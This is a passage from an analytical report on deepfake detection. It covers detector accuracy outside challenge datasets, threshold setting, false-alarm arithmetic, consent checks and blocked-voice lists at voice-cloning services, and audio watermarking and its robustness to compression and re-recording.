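| Detector | AUC on ASVspoof 2019 | AUC as released | AUC after retraining | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 84% |
| RawNet2 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 82% |
| P3 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 86% |

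As released, AASIST ranked the recordings slightly worse than chance. P3 flagged every recording as fake, so it was right only 36% of the time. The best of eight commercial detectors reached an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 89%, only a little better than the retrained open detectors. Chandra and colleagues suggest that commercial developers may have an advantage mainly because of the training data they chose.

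The recovery after retraining shows that the fakes contained traces software could learn. But the test recordings came from the same year and largely the same sources as the new training data, so the retrained scores are probably weak evidence of how well these detectors would do on the following year's fakes.

The commercial result has a different weakness, which Chandra and colleagues acknowledge. When the team could not trace the source of a recording, it labelled the recording as fake only if something about it sounded or seemed wrong and at least two commercial detectors flagged it. Fakes that commercial detectors missed were therefore more likely to be labelled "unknown" and left out of the test. This may make the commercial detectors look better than they are. However, users tended to submit items they found hard to judge, which would make the collection harder than ordinary social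 media.

Video and image detectors had similar problems. The best open detectors, as released, had AUCs of 0.63 for video and 0.56 for images. The best commercial detectors reached accuracies of 78% for video and 82% for images. In *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, Pirogov and Artemev (2025) tested detectors on more than 500,000 face swaps that they made themselves. Fewer than half of the detectors reached an AUC above 0.60, and ordinary JPEG compression could lower the results considerably.

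### Thresholds fixed in advance

In practice, users have to set a detector's threshold in advance. *Reality Check* (Schäfer and Steinebach, 2026) tests what happens when they set it using challenge data.

Researchers trained five detectors on ASVspoof 5 and tested them on two other datasets, In-the-Wild and SocialDF. SocialDF, the newer of the two, gave them 967 fake and 503 real videos, which they downloaded almost entirely from Instagram. They separated the speech from any music before the test. The strongest detector overall, which combined AASIST with wav2vec 2.0, had an equal error rate of 7.4% on ASVspoof 5, 10.6% on In-the-Wild and about 38% on SocialDF.

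The best threshold differed between collections, and not always in the same direction. For AASIST alone, the equal-error threshold was 5.61 on ASVspoof 5 but 1.94 on In-the-Wild. Higher scores mean that speech is more likely to be real, so a user who kept the ASVspoof 5 threshold would have rejected many real recordings. For the version with wav2vec 2.0, the threshold was 2.51 on ASVspoof 5 and 3.11 on In-the-Wild, so keeping the ASVspoof 5 threshold let more fakes through.

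Schäfer and Steinebach tried three ways of setting the threshold in advance, and the choice made a large difference. On In-the-Wild, the detector with wav2vec 2.0 had an F1 score of 65% when it accepted any recording it scored as more likely real than fake, 78% with the equal-error threshold from ASVspoof 5, and 88% with the threshold that had given the best F1 score on ASVspoof 5.

They compare these figures with 91% for a threshold chosen with the answers known. This comparison probably exaggerates the loss, because their SocialDF results suggest that they calculated the two kinds of score differently. A detector that accepts all 1,470 recordings as real has an F1 score of 51% for real speech and zero for fakes, and they report the average, 25.49%. But their score of 52.66% at an EER of 38.12% matches the F1 score for real speech alone.

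The detectors did poorly on SocialDF however the results are interpreted. When they averaged their scores over each whole recording and chose the more likely label, they classified every fake as real. Their best F1 score with any threshold fixed in advance was 53%, compared with about 49% for random guessing on this mix of real and fake recordings.

*Speech DF Arena*, a public leaderboard by Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), pools the scores from 14 collections and finds one threshold for all of them. The open detector XLSR-Mamba had an average equal error rate (EER) of 14.2% when each collection had its own threshold, and a pooled EER of 20.1% with a single one. Among commercial detectors, Syntra's EER rose from 5.8% to 11.3%, but Whispeak's stayed at about 3%, so a single threshold can work across varied recordings. The comparison is rough because larger collections count for more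 in the pooled figure, and a few detectors appeared to improve.

Tests of face detectors have the same weakness. *When AUC Misleads* (Nguyen, Radoi and colleagues, 2026) found that averaging a face detector's AUC over separate collections consistently overstated its performance on a mixture of them. This can happen when a detector ranks the videos within each collection correctly but gives all the videos in one collection higher scores than those in another.

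### Signs that the gap is narrowing

Some early results were poor partly because researchers had not tuned the detectors well. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) re-examined an image detector that had reached only 63% accuracy on Deepfake-Eval-2024 after retraining. Calling every image fake would have scored 61%. They trained the whole network instead of only its last layer and chose the training settings more carefully, which raised accuracy to 81%, compared with 82% for the best commercial detector.

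At a stricter setting, their best model could catch more than 30% of the fakes without flagging any real image in the test, but they had trained it on images from the same collection. Their work closes most of the gap between open and commercial image detectors, but it doesn't show that either kind would do well on fakes from other sources.

For audio, *Can External Sources Help the Knowledge Cut-off Issues in Audio Deepfake Detection?* (2025) tests a way to use recent examples without retraining. To judge a new recording, the software looks up similar ones in a labelled database. With examples from Deepfake-Eval-2024, the EER was about 15% on four-second clips and 12% on 30-second clips. The retrained P3 detector also had an EER of about 15% on four-second segments, so the lookup seems to do roughly as well as retraining. The lookup still requires someone to collect and label recent fakes.

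Commercial detectors have improved quickly on some collections. In 2025, Dowerah and colleagues reported an EER of 1.3% for Whispeak on In-the-Wild and 9.9% on ASVspoof 5. By November 2026, their leaderboard listed EERs on ASVspoof 5 of 0.71% for a second version of Whispeak and 0.45% for a newer detector from Resemble AI, whose previous detector had scored 16.3%.

The detector maker Neural Defend reports still lower error rates for its own product, ARCAS 290M. *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tests it on ten public collections, totalling 5.6 million recordings, without adjusting it to any of them. Its EER was 0.14% on ASVspoof 5 and 11.05% on ML-ITW. The lowest EER Li and colleagues had reached on ML-ITW in March was 27.65%, so this is a large improvement within a year.

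Errors on laboratory data have fallen faster than errors on in-the-wild data. The ARCAS detector's equal error rate was about 80 times as high on ML-ITW as on ASVspoof 5. At its normal threshold, it missed 21% of the fakes in ML-ITW and flagged 4.3% of the real recordings. Most of the missed fakes received very low scores for being fake, so lowering the threshold enough to catch them would flag many more real recordings.

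ARCAS also ranked first among 28 systems, with an accuracy of 99.93%, on a leaderboard run by the company Podonos. A companion paper, *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), cites an October update in which 13 systems exceeded 95%. Podonos does not release its labels, which makes it harder to tune a detector to the test. The fakes came from modern voice-cloning systems, but Podonos did not collect them from circulation. The results are therefore better evidence of how detectors handle new generators than of how they handle fakes that have been changed as they circulate.

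### New generators and altered sound

A new speech generator may leave traces that were not in a detector's training data. Xie and colleagues found that the five best entries in their 2026 challenge tended to fail on a few generators and on replayed speech, while doing well elsewhere. *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?* (Ge, Wang and Yamagishi, 2026) tested detectors on real or fake speech mixed with real or fake background sounds. The detectors missed fake speech more often than fake background sounds, mainly because some of the speech came from a source absent from their training data.

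New generators do not always lower a detector's accuracy much. In the listening game run by Müller and Choong, a detector scored 95.5% in 2021 and 94.5% in 2026, although the number of speech systems had grown from 13 to 138. Its accuracy was above 84% for every family of generators. Better methods can also make up for some missing examples. In the challenge run by Xie and colleagues, the winner scored 14 points higher than the best baseline with the same labelled training speech.

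The in-the-wild collections are going out of date. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) notes that neither In-the-Wild nor Deepfake-Eval-2024 contains speech from some of the newest generators, such as Dia2 and Maya1. A low error rate on In-the-Wild, which dates from 2022, may be a poor guide to how well a detector performs on current fakes.

Changes to a recording after it is made can affect detection as much as the generator does. In one of the collections that Selvarajan and colleagues used, the same 12 programs had reconstructed speech from several sources. The EER for ARCAS was 0.3% for speech from podcasts, 0.4% for audiobooks and 5.4% for YouTube, where the audio was already compressed and often noisy. In another collection, ARCAS detected 99.8% of the original fakes but only 58% after they were played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded.

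Room echo also makes detectors less accurate. When Dowerah and colleagues added simulated echo to the ASVspoof 5 recordings, the error rates of three leading open detectors rose by about half. A detector has to distinguish the traces left by a generator from those left by a room, a microphone and a compression program, and its training examples may not have included all of them.

Chandra and colleagues listened to 2,000 four-second clips to find out when the retrained audio detectors made mistakes. When music played in the background, accuracy was about 18% lower and the rate of missed fakes was 26% higher. Other background noise lowered accuracy by about 8%. People often add music to fakes on social media, so this weakness affects ordinary posts as well as deliberate attempts to mislead a detector.

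Accuracy fell by 35% on silent clips, partly because the test split long fakes into four-second pieces. This can produce a piece with no speech, which no detector could reasonably be expected to recognise as fake. Human listeners could not identify a cause for many other errors.

Developers could reduce these problems with training data that match the intended use, but such data are hard to get. *ICLAD* (2026) notes that privacy concerns limit access to real recordings, and that a monotonous, noisy call to a call centre sounds very different from an expressive voice on social media. A detector trained on one may not work well on the other.

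### Languages and partial edits

Retrained detectors in the test by Chandra and colleagues were about 7% less accurate on other languages than on English. Results for individual languages contradict each other, so this gap doesn't show that some languages are harder for detectors in general. For example, Li and colleagues found EERs of 16%, 43% and 80% for three detectors on the French recordings in ML-ITW. The detector with an EER of 80% mostly ranked the fakes as more genuine than the real speech.

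The languages on which a detector does worst can also differ between collections. In the tests by Selvarajan and colleagues, the EER for ARCAS on ML-ITW was 2.4% for Spanish and 28.7% for Portuguese, but on a collection of partly faked audiobooks it was 7.1% for Spanish and 3.2% for Portuguese. The recordings chosen for each language therefore seem to matter more than the language itself. Small samples also make the comparison less reliable, since ML-ITW has only 44 Russian fakes and even fewer in some other languages.

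Detectors can also raise more false alarms in some languages than in others. ARCAS flagged 22% of the real Polish audiobook recordings as fake, compared with less than 5% in every other language in that collection. El Kheir and colleagues found that otherwise strong detectors had severe biases related to the speaker's gender, the language and the audio quality. An average error rate can hide that one group of people faces far more false alarms than another.

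Partial edits are also hard to detect, because most of the speech is genuine. Someone may replace only a phrase in a real recording. Like the forensic examiner's software, ARCAS scores each recording as a whole. On a collection of such edits, it caught nearly every recording that was wholly fake, 65% of those in which a quarter to a half of the speech was fake, and only 4% of those in which less than a tenth was.

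In another test, the detector ARCAS was apparently detecting an editing program's neural codec rather than the word the program had changed. It caught about a third of the files with a single changed word, but it caught all of them when the whole file had passed through the codec, even though the edits were the same.

### Shortcuts in the training data

A detector sometimes learns an accidental difference between the real and fake examples instead of anything about speech generation. The best-known example is silence. *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, a 2026 paper on this shortcut, explains that real recordings in the ASVspoof 2019 data have longer silences at the beginning and end than the fakes. A program that measures only the length of the opening silence can classify those recordings much better than chance.

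A detector trained on such data may score very well in the challenge and fail once someone trims the recordings. Video collections can have the reverse flaw. *DeepFake Doctor* (2025) reports that in FakeAVCeleb, a widely used collection, clips with fake audio begin with a short silence that the real clips lack. A detector that had learned to rely on silence in one collection would mistake real clips for fake ones, and fake for real, in the other.

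More varied training data weaken these shortcuts but don't remove them. *Evidence Subspace Projection* (2026) measured how much detectors built on pretrained models depended on different properties of a recording. Training on the uniform ASVspoof 2019 data made them depend more on simple properties of the signal, while training on ASVspoof 5 made them depend less. An additional round of training reduced most of the remaining dependence, but some reliance on silence persisted.

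Reliance on shortcuts may help explain the results on other collections. A detector that relies on an accidental clue can fail on clean studio speech as easily as on a noisy clip from social media, because a change in that clue is enough to make it fail.

### When fakes are rare

The drop in accuracy outside the challenges matters most when fakes are rare. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 calls and 100 of them are fake. A detector with T27's error rate on the challenge data, 3.30%, would catch 97 of the fakes and wrongly flag about 3,300 of the 99,900 real calls. At T27's In-the-Wild error rate, it would catch 87 fakes and wrongly flag about 13,400 real calls.

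The same calculation is possible for ARCAS, using the two kinds of error at its normal threshold:

| Error rates taken from | Fakes caught | Real calls flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| T27 on ASVspoof 5 | 97 | About 3,300 | 2.8% |
| T27 on In-the-Wild | 87 | About 13,400 | 0.6% |
| ARCAS on ASVspoof 5 | Nearly 100 | About 160 | 38% |
| ARCAS on ML-ITW | 79 | About 4,300 | 1.8% |

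If T27 performed as it did on In-the-Wild rather than as it did on the challenge data, it would catch only ten fewer fakes but raise about 10,000 more false alarms. Staff who had to call back every flagged customer would find one fake in about 155 calls and might soon stop taking the alarms seriously. Even a detector that matched the ARCAS result on ASVspoof 5 would raise more false alarms than correct ones.

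These are illustrations, because no one has shown that calls to a bank resemble social media clips or audiobooks. T27's figures also assume the equal-error threshold, which a bank could not find in advance. To catch 87 fakes and have at least half of its alarms be correct, the detector could flag no more than 87 real calls, a false alarm rate below 0.1%.

The same detector could be much more useful where people already suspect a fake. About 39% of the audio recordings in Deepfake-Eval-2024 were fake. If 1,000 submissions had the same share of fakes, a detector with an error rate of 13.37% would catch about 338 of the 390 fakes and wrongly flag about 82 of the 610 real recordings. Roughly four out of five flagged recordings would therefore be fake.

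## Consent checks, blocked voices and limits on output

A company that offers voice cloning can refuse to make a recording, whereas a detector is only useful once the recording exists. Many services have a consent check, which tries to establish that the person whose voice would be copied has agreed to it. Some also restrict who can open an account, which voices can be copied, or what the copied voices can be made to say. Most of these measures turn away some honest customers as well as dishonest ones.

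### Ticking a box

The simplest consent check is a box that customers tick to declare that they have the right to use a voice. It doesn't show the company whose voice is in the recording or whether that person agreed. The box is still somewhat useful, because a false declaration is easier to act on later than no declaration, and an honest customer may stop to ask a colleague's permission before uploading her voice. Anyone can pass this check, including people who cannot speak.

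The Turkish service Alania-2 relies on a declaration for its instant (zero-shot) clones and stores the declaration with the voice. Saygili and colleagues acknowledge that this is the only safeguard against misuse of these clones. They have no specific policy on public figures beyond requiring consent.

### Speaking a consent phrase

A stronger check requires the target to agree out loud. *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) describes a demonstration by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. For each session, a language model writes a new sentence in which the speaker agrees to the use of their voice and names the cloning model. Speech recognition software compares what the person says with the text, and cloning starts only if the two match. A second sentence, on an everyday subject such as the weather, supplies a wider range of vowels and consonants.

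The cloning model then uses this same recording as its reference audio, so it copies the voice of the person who consented. An old podcast clip won't contain the required words. Hugging Face recommends recording directly from a microphone instead of accepting a file.

Speech recognition establishes only which words the recording contains. Hugging Face concedes that synthetic speech could pass the check, and suggests that later versions might also compare speaker embeddings. The code allows developers to change the demonstration to clone from other recordings. If they do, that comparison becomes essential, because without it one person could consent to the cloning of another person's voice.

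The check can also reject the right person if the software wrongly transcribes speech with a strong accent or a stammer, even when the speaker has read every word correctly.

### Matching a live reading to the recordings

Alania-2 has a stricter check for its fine-tuned "professional" clones. The voice's owner has 15 minutes to read a Turkish sentence aloud in the browser. The service picks the sentence at random from about three million combinations. Speech recognition software must recognise the sentence, and the speaker embedding of the reading must match the uploaded recordings.

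Saygili and colleagues set the match threshold at a similarity of 0.45, using recordings of 13 people who agreed to take part. They report that this threshold rejects 0.5% of genuine readings and accepts 0.45% of pairs from different people. In a live test, another person's reading scored 0.20, and the service rejected it within three seconds.

These error rates are less certain than they look. The second corresponds to 11 of the 2,460 pairs of recordings from different people. The 13 people form only 78 pairs, so most comparisons involve two people who have already been compared, and all 11 errors could come from one pair who sound alike. The rate for genuine readings can't come from simply counting rejections, because one rejection among the 84 pairs would be 1.2%. Even if the threshold rejected none of them, the true rate could be as high as about 3.5%, at 95% confidence.

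A speaker match cannot distinguish a person's voice from a close copy. Alania-2 therefore does not generate any challenge sentence that is still pending, so its clones can't be used to pass its own consent check. This rule covers only the company's service. The company would also need a detector to catch clones made elsewhere.

ElevenLabs uses a similar check called "Voice CAPTCHA", which compares an uploaded sample with a real-time recording of the user reading a newly generated script (*Strengthening and protecting elections*, 2026). The company's *Safety* page says verification is required for Professional Voice Cloning, its more elaborate product, but does not mention it for instant clones. Like Alania-2, ElevenLabs therefore seems to reserve the strictest check for the closest copies, although an instant clone may be good enough for a phone call.

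A voice match on a random sentence can show that the voice's owner took part, but not that they knew what the reading was for, so it doesn't fully establish consent. Hugging Face's consent phrase is better in this respect because the speaker has to name the model and agree to its use. A service could combine the two checks by asking the speaker to read a newly written consent phrase and comparing the voice with the uploaded recordings.

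### When the target can no longer speak

People who have lost their speech have one of the best reasons to clone a voice, but a consent check that requires a live reading excludes them. Someone with a degenerative illness may have years of home videos but no longer be able to read a sentence aloud. Someone with impaired speech may read the sentence and still fail the check, because the software cannot recognise the words or the voice no longer matches the old recordings.

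Under Alania-2's current rules, a person who cannot speak could still have an instant clone, which needs only a declaration, but not the closer copy that fine-tuning produces. Saygili and colleagues plan to add live verification to instant clones. This would close the gap they describe, but unless the company provides an alternative, it would also leave people who cannot speak with no way to clone their voices.

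ElevenLabs says its users include people who have lost their speech, and it accepts that its safeguards may sometimes block "good actors". Its *Safety* page does not describe a different check for users who cannot speak. Hugging Face also cites these users as a reason to offer voice cloning, but it requires the speaker to say the consent phrase aloud themselves.

A live reading shows both that the right person is present and that the recordings are theirs. If a customer can no longer speak, the service has to establish these facts separately. Staff could check the customer's identity on a video call, with the customer typing the answers, and then compare the recordings with older videos of the customer speaking. A speech therapist or relative could confirm the customer's account. These checks take staff time, and they have to be at least as demanding as a live reading because a fraudster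 might pretend to have lost the ability to speak.

Patients who expect to lose their speech could record their consent early. Hugging Face notes that a system can store the consent recording for later use if the consent phrase says so. This doesn't help someone who loses their speech suddenly, for example after a stroke.

### Six services in the Consumer Reports audit

In March 2025, the American non-profit Consumer Reports published an audit of six voice-cloning services. Brookman (2025) explains the method in his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*. Researchers chose companies whose tools were free or cheap and whose safeguards varied. They tried to clone a Consumer Reports employee's voice on each service from publicly available audio, and succeeded easily on four.

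| Service | Consent check in the audit | Only a name or email needed for an account? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Declaration | No | Cloned easily |
| Speechify | Declaration | Yes | Cloned easily |
| PlayHT | Declaration | Yes | Cloned easily |
| Lovo | Declaration | Yes | Cloned easily |
| Resemble AI | Spoken phrase, recorded live | No | Researchers got around the check |
| Descript | Spoken consent statement | Yes | Somewhat effective |

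News reports disagree about how many services failed. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* says four did not take basic steps to prevent unauthorised cloning, while Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* says five had safeguards that were easy to bypass. The fifth is Resemble AI, which had a technical check that the researchers easily got past, according to NBC Miami. Descript's consent statement was harder to fake.

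The audit identified which checks existed, but it used only one employee's voice, so it can't measure how often each check would stop an impostor. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* also notes the small sample and the study's reliance on companies' self-reports. The researchers chose the services partly for their differences, so the four-out-of-six result isn't an estimate for the whole market.

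At least two of the companies now describe more checks than Consumer Reports found in its audit. ElevenLabs, which asked only for a declaration at the time, now lists the live reading and a blocked-voice list among its safeguards. Speechify now asks users to read a script, according to Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which UCLA law students prepared for the advocacy group.

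The complaint, addressed to state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission, alleges that Speechify doesn't check whether the recording matches the script. It also says the company still relies on a declaration and that testers could clone former president Joe Biden's voice from a speech. These are an advocacy group's claims, not an official finding. If they are correct, Speechify's new step resembles Hugging Face's check but lacks the comparison between recording and script that makes that check work.

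### Vetting the customer

A service can also check who its customers are, since people may be less willing to commit fraud under their own names. This doesn't establish whose voice they are uploading. Consumer Reports recommends that companies collect credit card details as well as names and email addresses, so that they can trace fraudulent audio to a user. A card is weak evidence of identity because it may be stolen, and requiring one excludes people who don't have a card.

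OpenAI restricted its voice-cloning model, Voice Engine, much more tightly. In March 2024, it gave a small group of trusted partners access to custom voices. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) says these partners had agreed not to impersonate anyone without consent, to obtain the original speaker's explicit approval, and to tell listeners that the voices were AI-generated.

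With so few customers, a developer can examine each project and withdraw access if something goes wrong. It still relies on its partners' honesty and competence to obtain genuine consent. Almost everyone else has no access, however good their reason. Consumer Reports suggests a less restrictive version in which a company supervises the cloning instead of offering a do-it-yourself product. Supervised cloning could also suit customers who cannot do a live reading.

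### What a blocked-voice list costs

A blocked-voice list is a set of stored voices, usually of public figures, that a service refuses to clone. Software typically compares the speaker embedding of each upload with those of the listed voices. ElevenLabs calls its version "No Go Voices" and says it covers public officials, political candidates, celebrities and other well-known people. The company expands the list as new election campaigns begin.

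A list of blocked voices protects only the people on it. AP's *Tests find AI tools readily create election lies* (2024) reports that in an early test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, ElevenLabs blocked the voices of American and British politicians but not those of prominent EU politicians. A list of famous people also doesn't protect private individuals. Several consumers Brookman quotes had received calls in what sounded like a grandchild's voice.

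Adding more people to the list makes it more likely to refuse an innocent customer. Suppose that the software wrongly matches a customer to any given stored voice 0.1% of the time. The chance of not matching one stored voice is then 0.999. If the matches are independent, the chance of not matching any of 1,000 voices is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or 0.368:

chance of refusal = 1 − 0.999^1000 = 0.632

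The service would turn away about 63% of its innocent customers. The same formula gives these refusal rates for other lists:

| Wrong matches per stored voice | 100 voices | 1,000 voices | 10,000 voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45% | 36% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

The top row uses the rate that Saygili and colleagues report for their live reading. That rate causes little trouble there because the software compares the reading with only one person's recordings. With the same threshold, a check against a list of 1,000 voices would refuse almost everybody.

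With a list of about 1,000 blocked voices, the software could make only one wrong match per 100,000 comparisons if it were to refuse just 1% of innocent customers. A tester would need about 300,000 independent, error-free comparisons to show that the rate was that low. A stricter threshold would reduce wrong matches but let more of the blocked voices through.

In practice, the matches aren't independent, because some voices resemble many others. If all the wrong matches involved the same tenth of customers, who matched each stored voice 1% of the time, the average rate would still be 0.1%, but the service would refuse about 10% of customers instead of 63%. Those customers would almost always fail, and might fail at other services with similar lists. People with trained voices could be one such group, since about half of the freelance actors' real recordings in Kato's study matched somebody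 else.

A match with a voice on the blocked list could lead to a further check instead of a refusal. A customer who sounds like a senator could then do a live reading to show that the voice is his own. ElevenLabs has both a list and a live reading but doesn't say whether a match on the list leads to a reading. The customer's clone might still pass for the senator, though, which the list is meant to prevent.

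### Preset voices and the GPT-4o classifier

A developer can avoid judging customers' recordings by accepting none and instead offering a few preset voices made with people who agreed to it. OpenAI did this in November 2023, when it released a text-to-speech service with six voices, each based on a 15-second sample from a professional actor.

Limiting customers to preset voices stops them from choosing whom to impersonate, but it also rules out every legitimate use of cloning. Preset voices can still be used for fraud that doesn't depend on a particular person's voice. The Consumer Federation of America alleges that Speechify's preset voices, like its cloned ones, read out scam scripts that the federation's testers had written.

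The model behind the presets may still be able to copy other voices. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, takes in speech and produces speech directly. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), an account of the model's risks and safeguards, reports that in rare cases during testing the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice.

To keep the model to approved voices, OpenAI trained it on examples of ideal answers in those voices and added a separate classifier that compares the output voice with the chosen preset. The classifier runs while the model is speaking and stops the output if the voice doesn't match.

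OpenAI tested the classifier on speech in other preset voices, clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt, and samples of human speech. OpenAI reported that the classifier caught 100% of "meaningful deviations" from the approved voice. The classifier's precision, the share of stopped outputs that were deviations, was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages. OpenAI concluded that the remaining risk was minimal.

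The system card does not give the number of samples or define a meaningful deviation, so the strength of the 100% result is hard to judge. Precision also depends on how common deviations are in the test. If the English test had contained 1,000 deviations and 1,000 normal conversations, a precision of 0.96 would mean that the classifier stopped about 42 normal conversations. At that rate, if one real conversation in 10,000 contained a deviation, the classifier would interrupt about 420 normal conversations for every deviation it caught. If deviations made up a smaller share of the test, the same precision would imply fewer interruptions.

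OpenAI acknowledges that the classifier may end too many non-English conversations. The one-point difference in precision is weak evidence of how often this happened to users.

This kind of classifier avoids the main problem with a blocked-voice list because it compares the output with one approved voice, so its error rate doesn't depend on the number of public figures. It also protects private individuals, because any voice other than the preset counts as a deviation. The evaluation shows how well OpenAI could keep GPT-4o to its preset voices, but it didn't test how well the unrestricted model could copy a chosen target.

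In more recent work on voice services, Saygili and colleagues report error rates for the live reading in Alania-2. ElevenLabs' 2026 account of its safeguards gives none for its live reading or its blocked-voice list, so outsiders cannot tell how many impostors get through the checks or how many honest customers fail them.

Some services also restrict what a voice may say. OpenAI ran its usual moderation software on transcripts of GPT-4o's speech, and ElevenLabs uses automated systems that look for scams and can block some content before the model generates it. Consumer Reports recommends filters for phrases that are common in fraud. Such a filter could stop a crude scam script, but it might also block a crime novel or a bank's training material. It could also miss the many fraudulent requests that use ordinary words, such as asking a colleague to approve a payment.

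### Consent for faces in Sora

Developers can apply the same checks to faces. OpenAI's video app Sora, launched in autumn 2025, let people record their face and voice to create a "character", originally called a "cameo", that could appear in generated videos. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* explains that the character's owner decided who could use it and could withdraw permission at any time. Owners could also see every video that included them, even other users' drafts. A single consent check at the start does not give people this control over later uses.

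OpenAI also took steps to block depictions of public figures who had not created characters, but users still made Sora videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025). Cranston, OpenAI and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA issued a joint statement about stronger protections on 20 October 2025.

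A recorded consent step cannot work for the dead. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*, reports that OpenAI stopped depictions of King after his daughter objected to disrespectful videos users had made of him. The law review article *Forgiveness Before Permission* criticises this approach for leaving individuals and estates to search for misuse and request its removal. A developer could instead block historical figures until their estates agree, but it would have to decide which figures to block and who can consent on their behalf. It would also probably refuse some satire and educational uses.

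OpenAI later let users turn uploaded photographs of other people into videos. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* says that users had to declare that everyone in the picture had consented. To compensate for this weaker check, OpenAI restricted these videos more than those made with characters. Alania-2 also has a weaker check for one of its products and compensates by making the copy less faithful.

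Sora's safeguards have only a short record. On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was shutting the app down (AP, 2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) places the announcement six months after the launch and attributes the shutdown to the company's efforts to simplify its products.

Video platforms can look for copied faces even in videos they did not generate. In September 2026, YouTube added voice matching to the software it uses to find videos that imitate creators. Macdonald (2026), in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*, describes voice matching as an extra layer intended to make matches more accurate.

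A platform could greatly reduce the false matches that make long lists impractical by requiring both the face and the voice to match. If each check had a false-match rate of 0.1% and their errors were independent, both would be wrong only once in a million comparisons. An innocent video compared with 1,000 stored people would then have about a 0.1% chance of a false match, instead of 63% with one check. But the platform would miss any fake that combined a person's face with somebody else's voice.

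## Watermarks, provenance records and tracing

When a consent check fails, a developer may still be able to show afterwards that its model made the recording. Several developers now watermark the speech their models generate by adding a signal that software can read but listeners can't hear. Detectors that don't rely on a watermark look instead for traces that a model leaves by accident.

### How an audio watermark works

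AudioSeal, which San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) presented in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*, is an early design that newer papers still use for comparison. It consists of two neural networks. The first takes a finished recording and produces a second, much quieter signal of the same length, and the software adds the two together:

marked recording = original recording + watermark

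The watermark gets louder and quieter with the speech, because people rarely notice a quiet sound when a louder one has the same frequencies at the same time. The second network, the reader, gives each audio sample (16,000 a second) a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to carry the watermark.

San Roman and colleagues trained the network that adds the mark together with the one that reads it, penalising the first for audible changes and the second for wrong scores. They also added noise, echo and filtering, and replaced parts of the marked recordings with silence or unmarked sound, so the reader learned to find a mark that covers only part of a recording. When one second of a ten-second clip carried the mark, the reader located that second almost exactly. ARCAS missed nearly all recordings with edits that short. However, a watermark reader can find an edit only if the editing tool marked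 it.

To judge a whole recording, the watermark reader averages the scores and compares the result with a threshold. A tester can set the threshold by running the reader on unmarked recordings and choosing the score that only one in 1,000 of them exceeds. Even that may be too lenient for a large platform, because checking a billion unmarked recordings a day would produce a million false alarms.

A watermark can also carry a short message. AudioSeal's message is 16 bits long, which allows 65,536 labels that a service could assign to model versions or customers. Reading the label is harder than detecting the watermark. With 10,000 possible labels and a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, the detector recovered the right label from 56% of clips, averaged over many kinds of editing. About 12% of its attributions were wrong, which implies that it found no watermark in roughly a third of the clips.

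### Compression and re-recording

Ordinary compression does little harm to a good watermark. Neural codecs can do much more. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) compared AudioSeal with a new scheme called DeltaMark:

| Test | Watermark | Compression | Marks found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Roman and colleagues | AudioSeal | MP3 or AAC | 100% | 0% |
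| San Roman and colleagues | AudioSeal | Neural codec | 98% | 1% |
| *Latent Audio Watermarking* | AudioSeal | MP3 or AAC | 100% | 0% |
| *Latent Audio Watermarking* | AudioSeal | Another neural codec, three settings | 55% to 91% | 0% |
| *Latent Audio Watermarking* | DeltaMark | The same codec and settings | 97% to 99.5% | 0.3% to 0.4% |

San Roman and colleagues chose the best threshold for each kind of editing knowing which recordings were marked, so the first two rows somewhat overstate performance. *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026) fixed the threshold in advance and put recordings through a neural codec eight times. With one codec, AudioSeal's reader flagged 82% of the marked recordings but also 75% of the unmarked ones, which suggests that watermarks need calibration as much as detectors do.

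The same paper proposes marking speech while the model generates it instead of adding a signal afterwards. After eight passes through each model's own codec, the new mark was still detectable in 81% of recordings from the spoken chatbot Moshi, and in 85% and 99.8% of those from two text-to-speech models. Marks added afterwards were detectable in at most 32% of recordings from the text-to-speech models. Marking during generation isn't enough by itself, because an older method of that kind, borrowed from text watermarking, fell below 10% on all three models.

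Playing a recording through a loudspeaker and recording it again often damages an audio watermark more than compression does. *SoK* (2025), a comparison of audio watermarks, found that re-recording made most of them unreadable, and that accuracy fell further as the microphone moved away from the loudspeaker. This matters for evidence because a victim who records a scam call by holding a second phone near the first makes this kind of copy.

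Marks can be lost in ordinary processing. They can also be removed on purpose, which is one reason San Roman and colleagues advise developers to keep the weights of the model that reads the marks private. Better training can reduce the losses from processing. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (Juvela, 2026) reports promising results against codecs not used in training when the training includes suitable neural codecs.

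### SynthID and the problem of many marks

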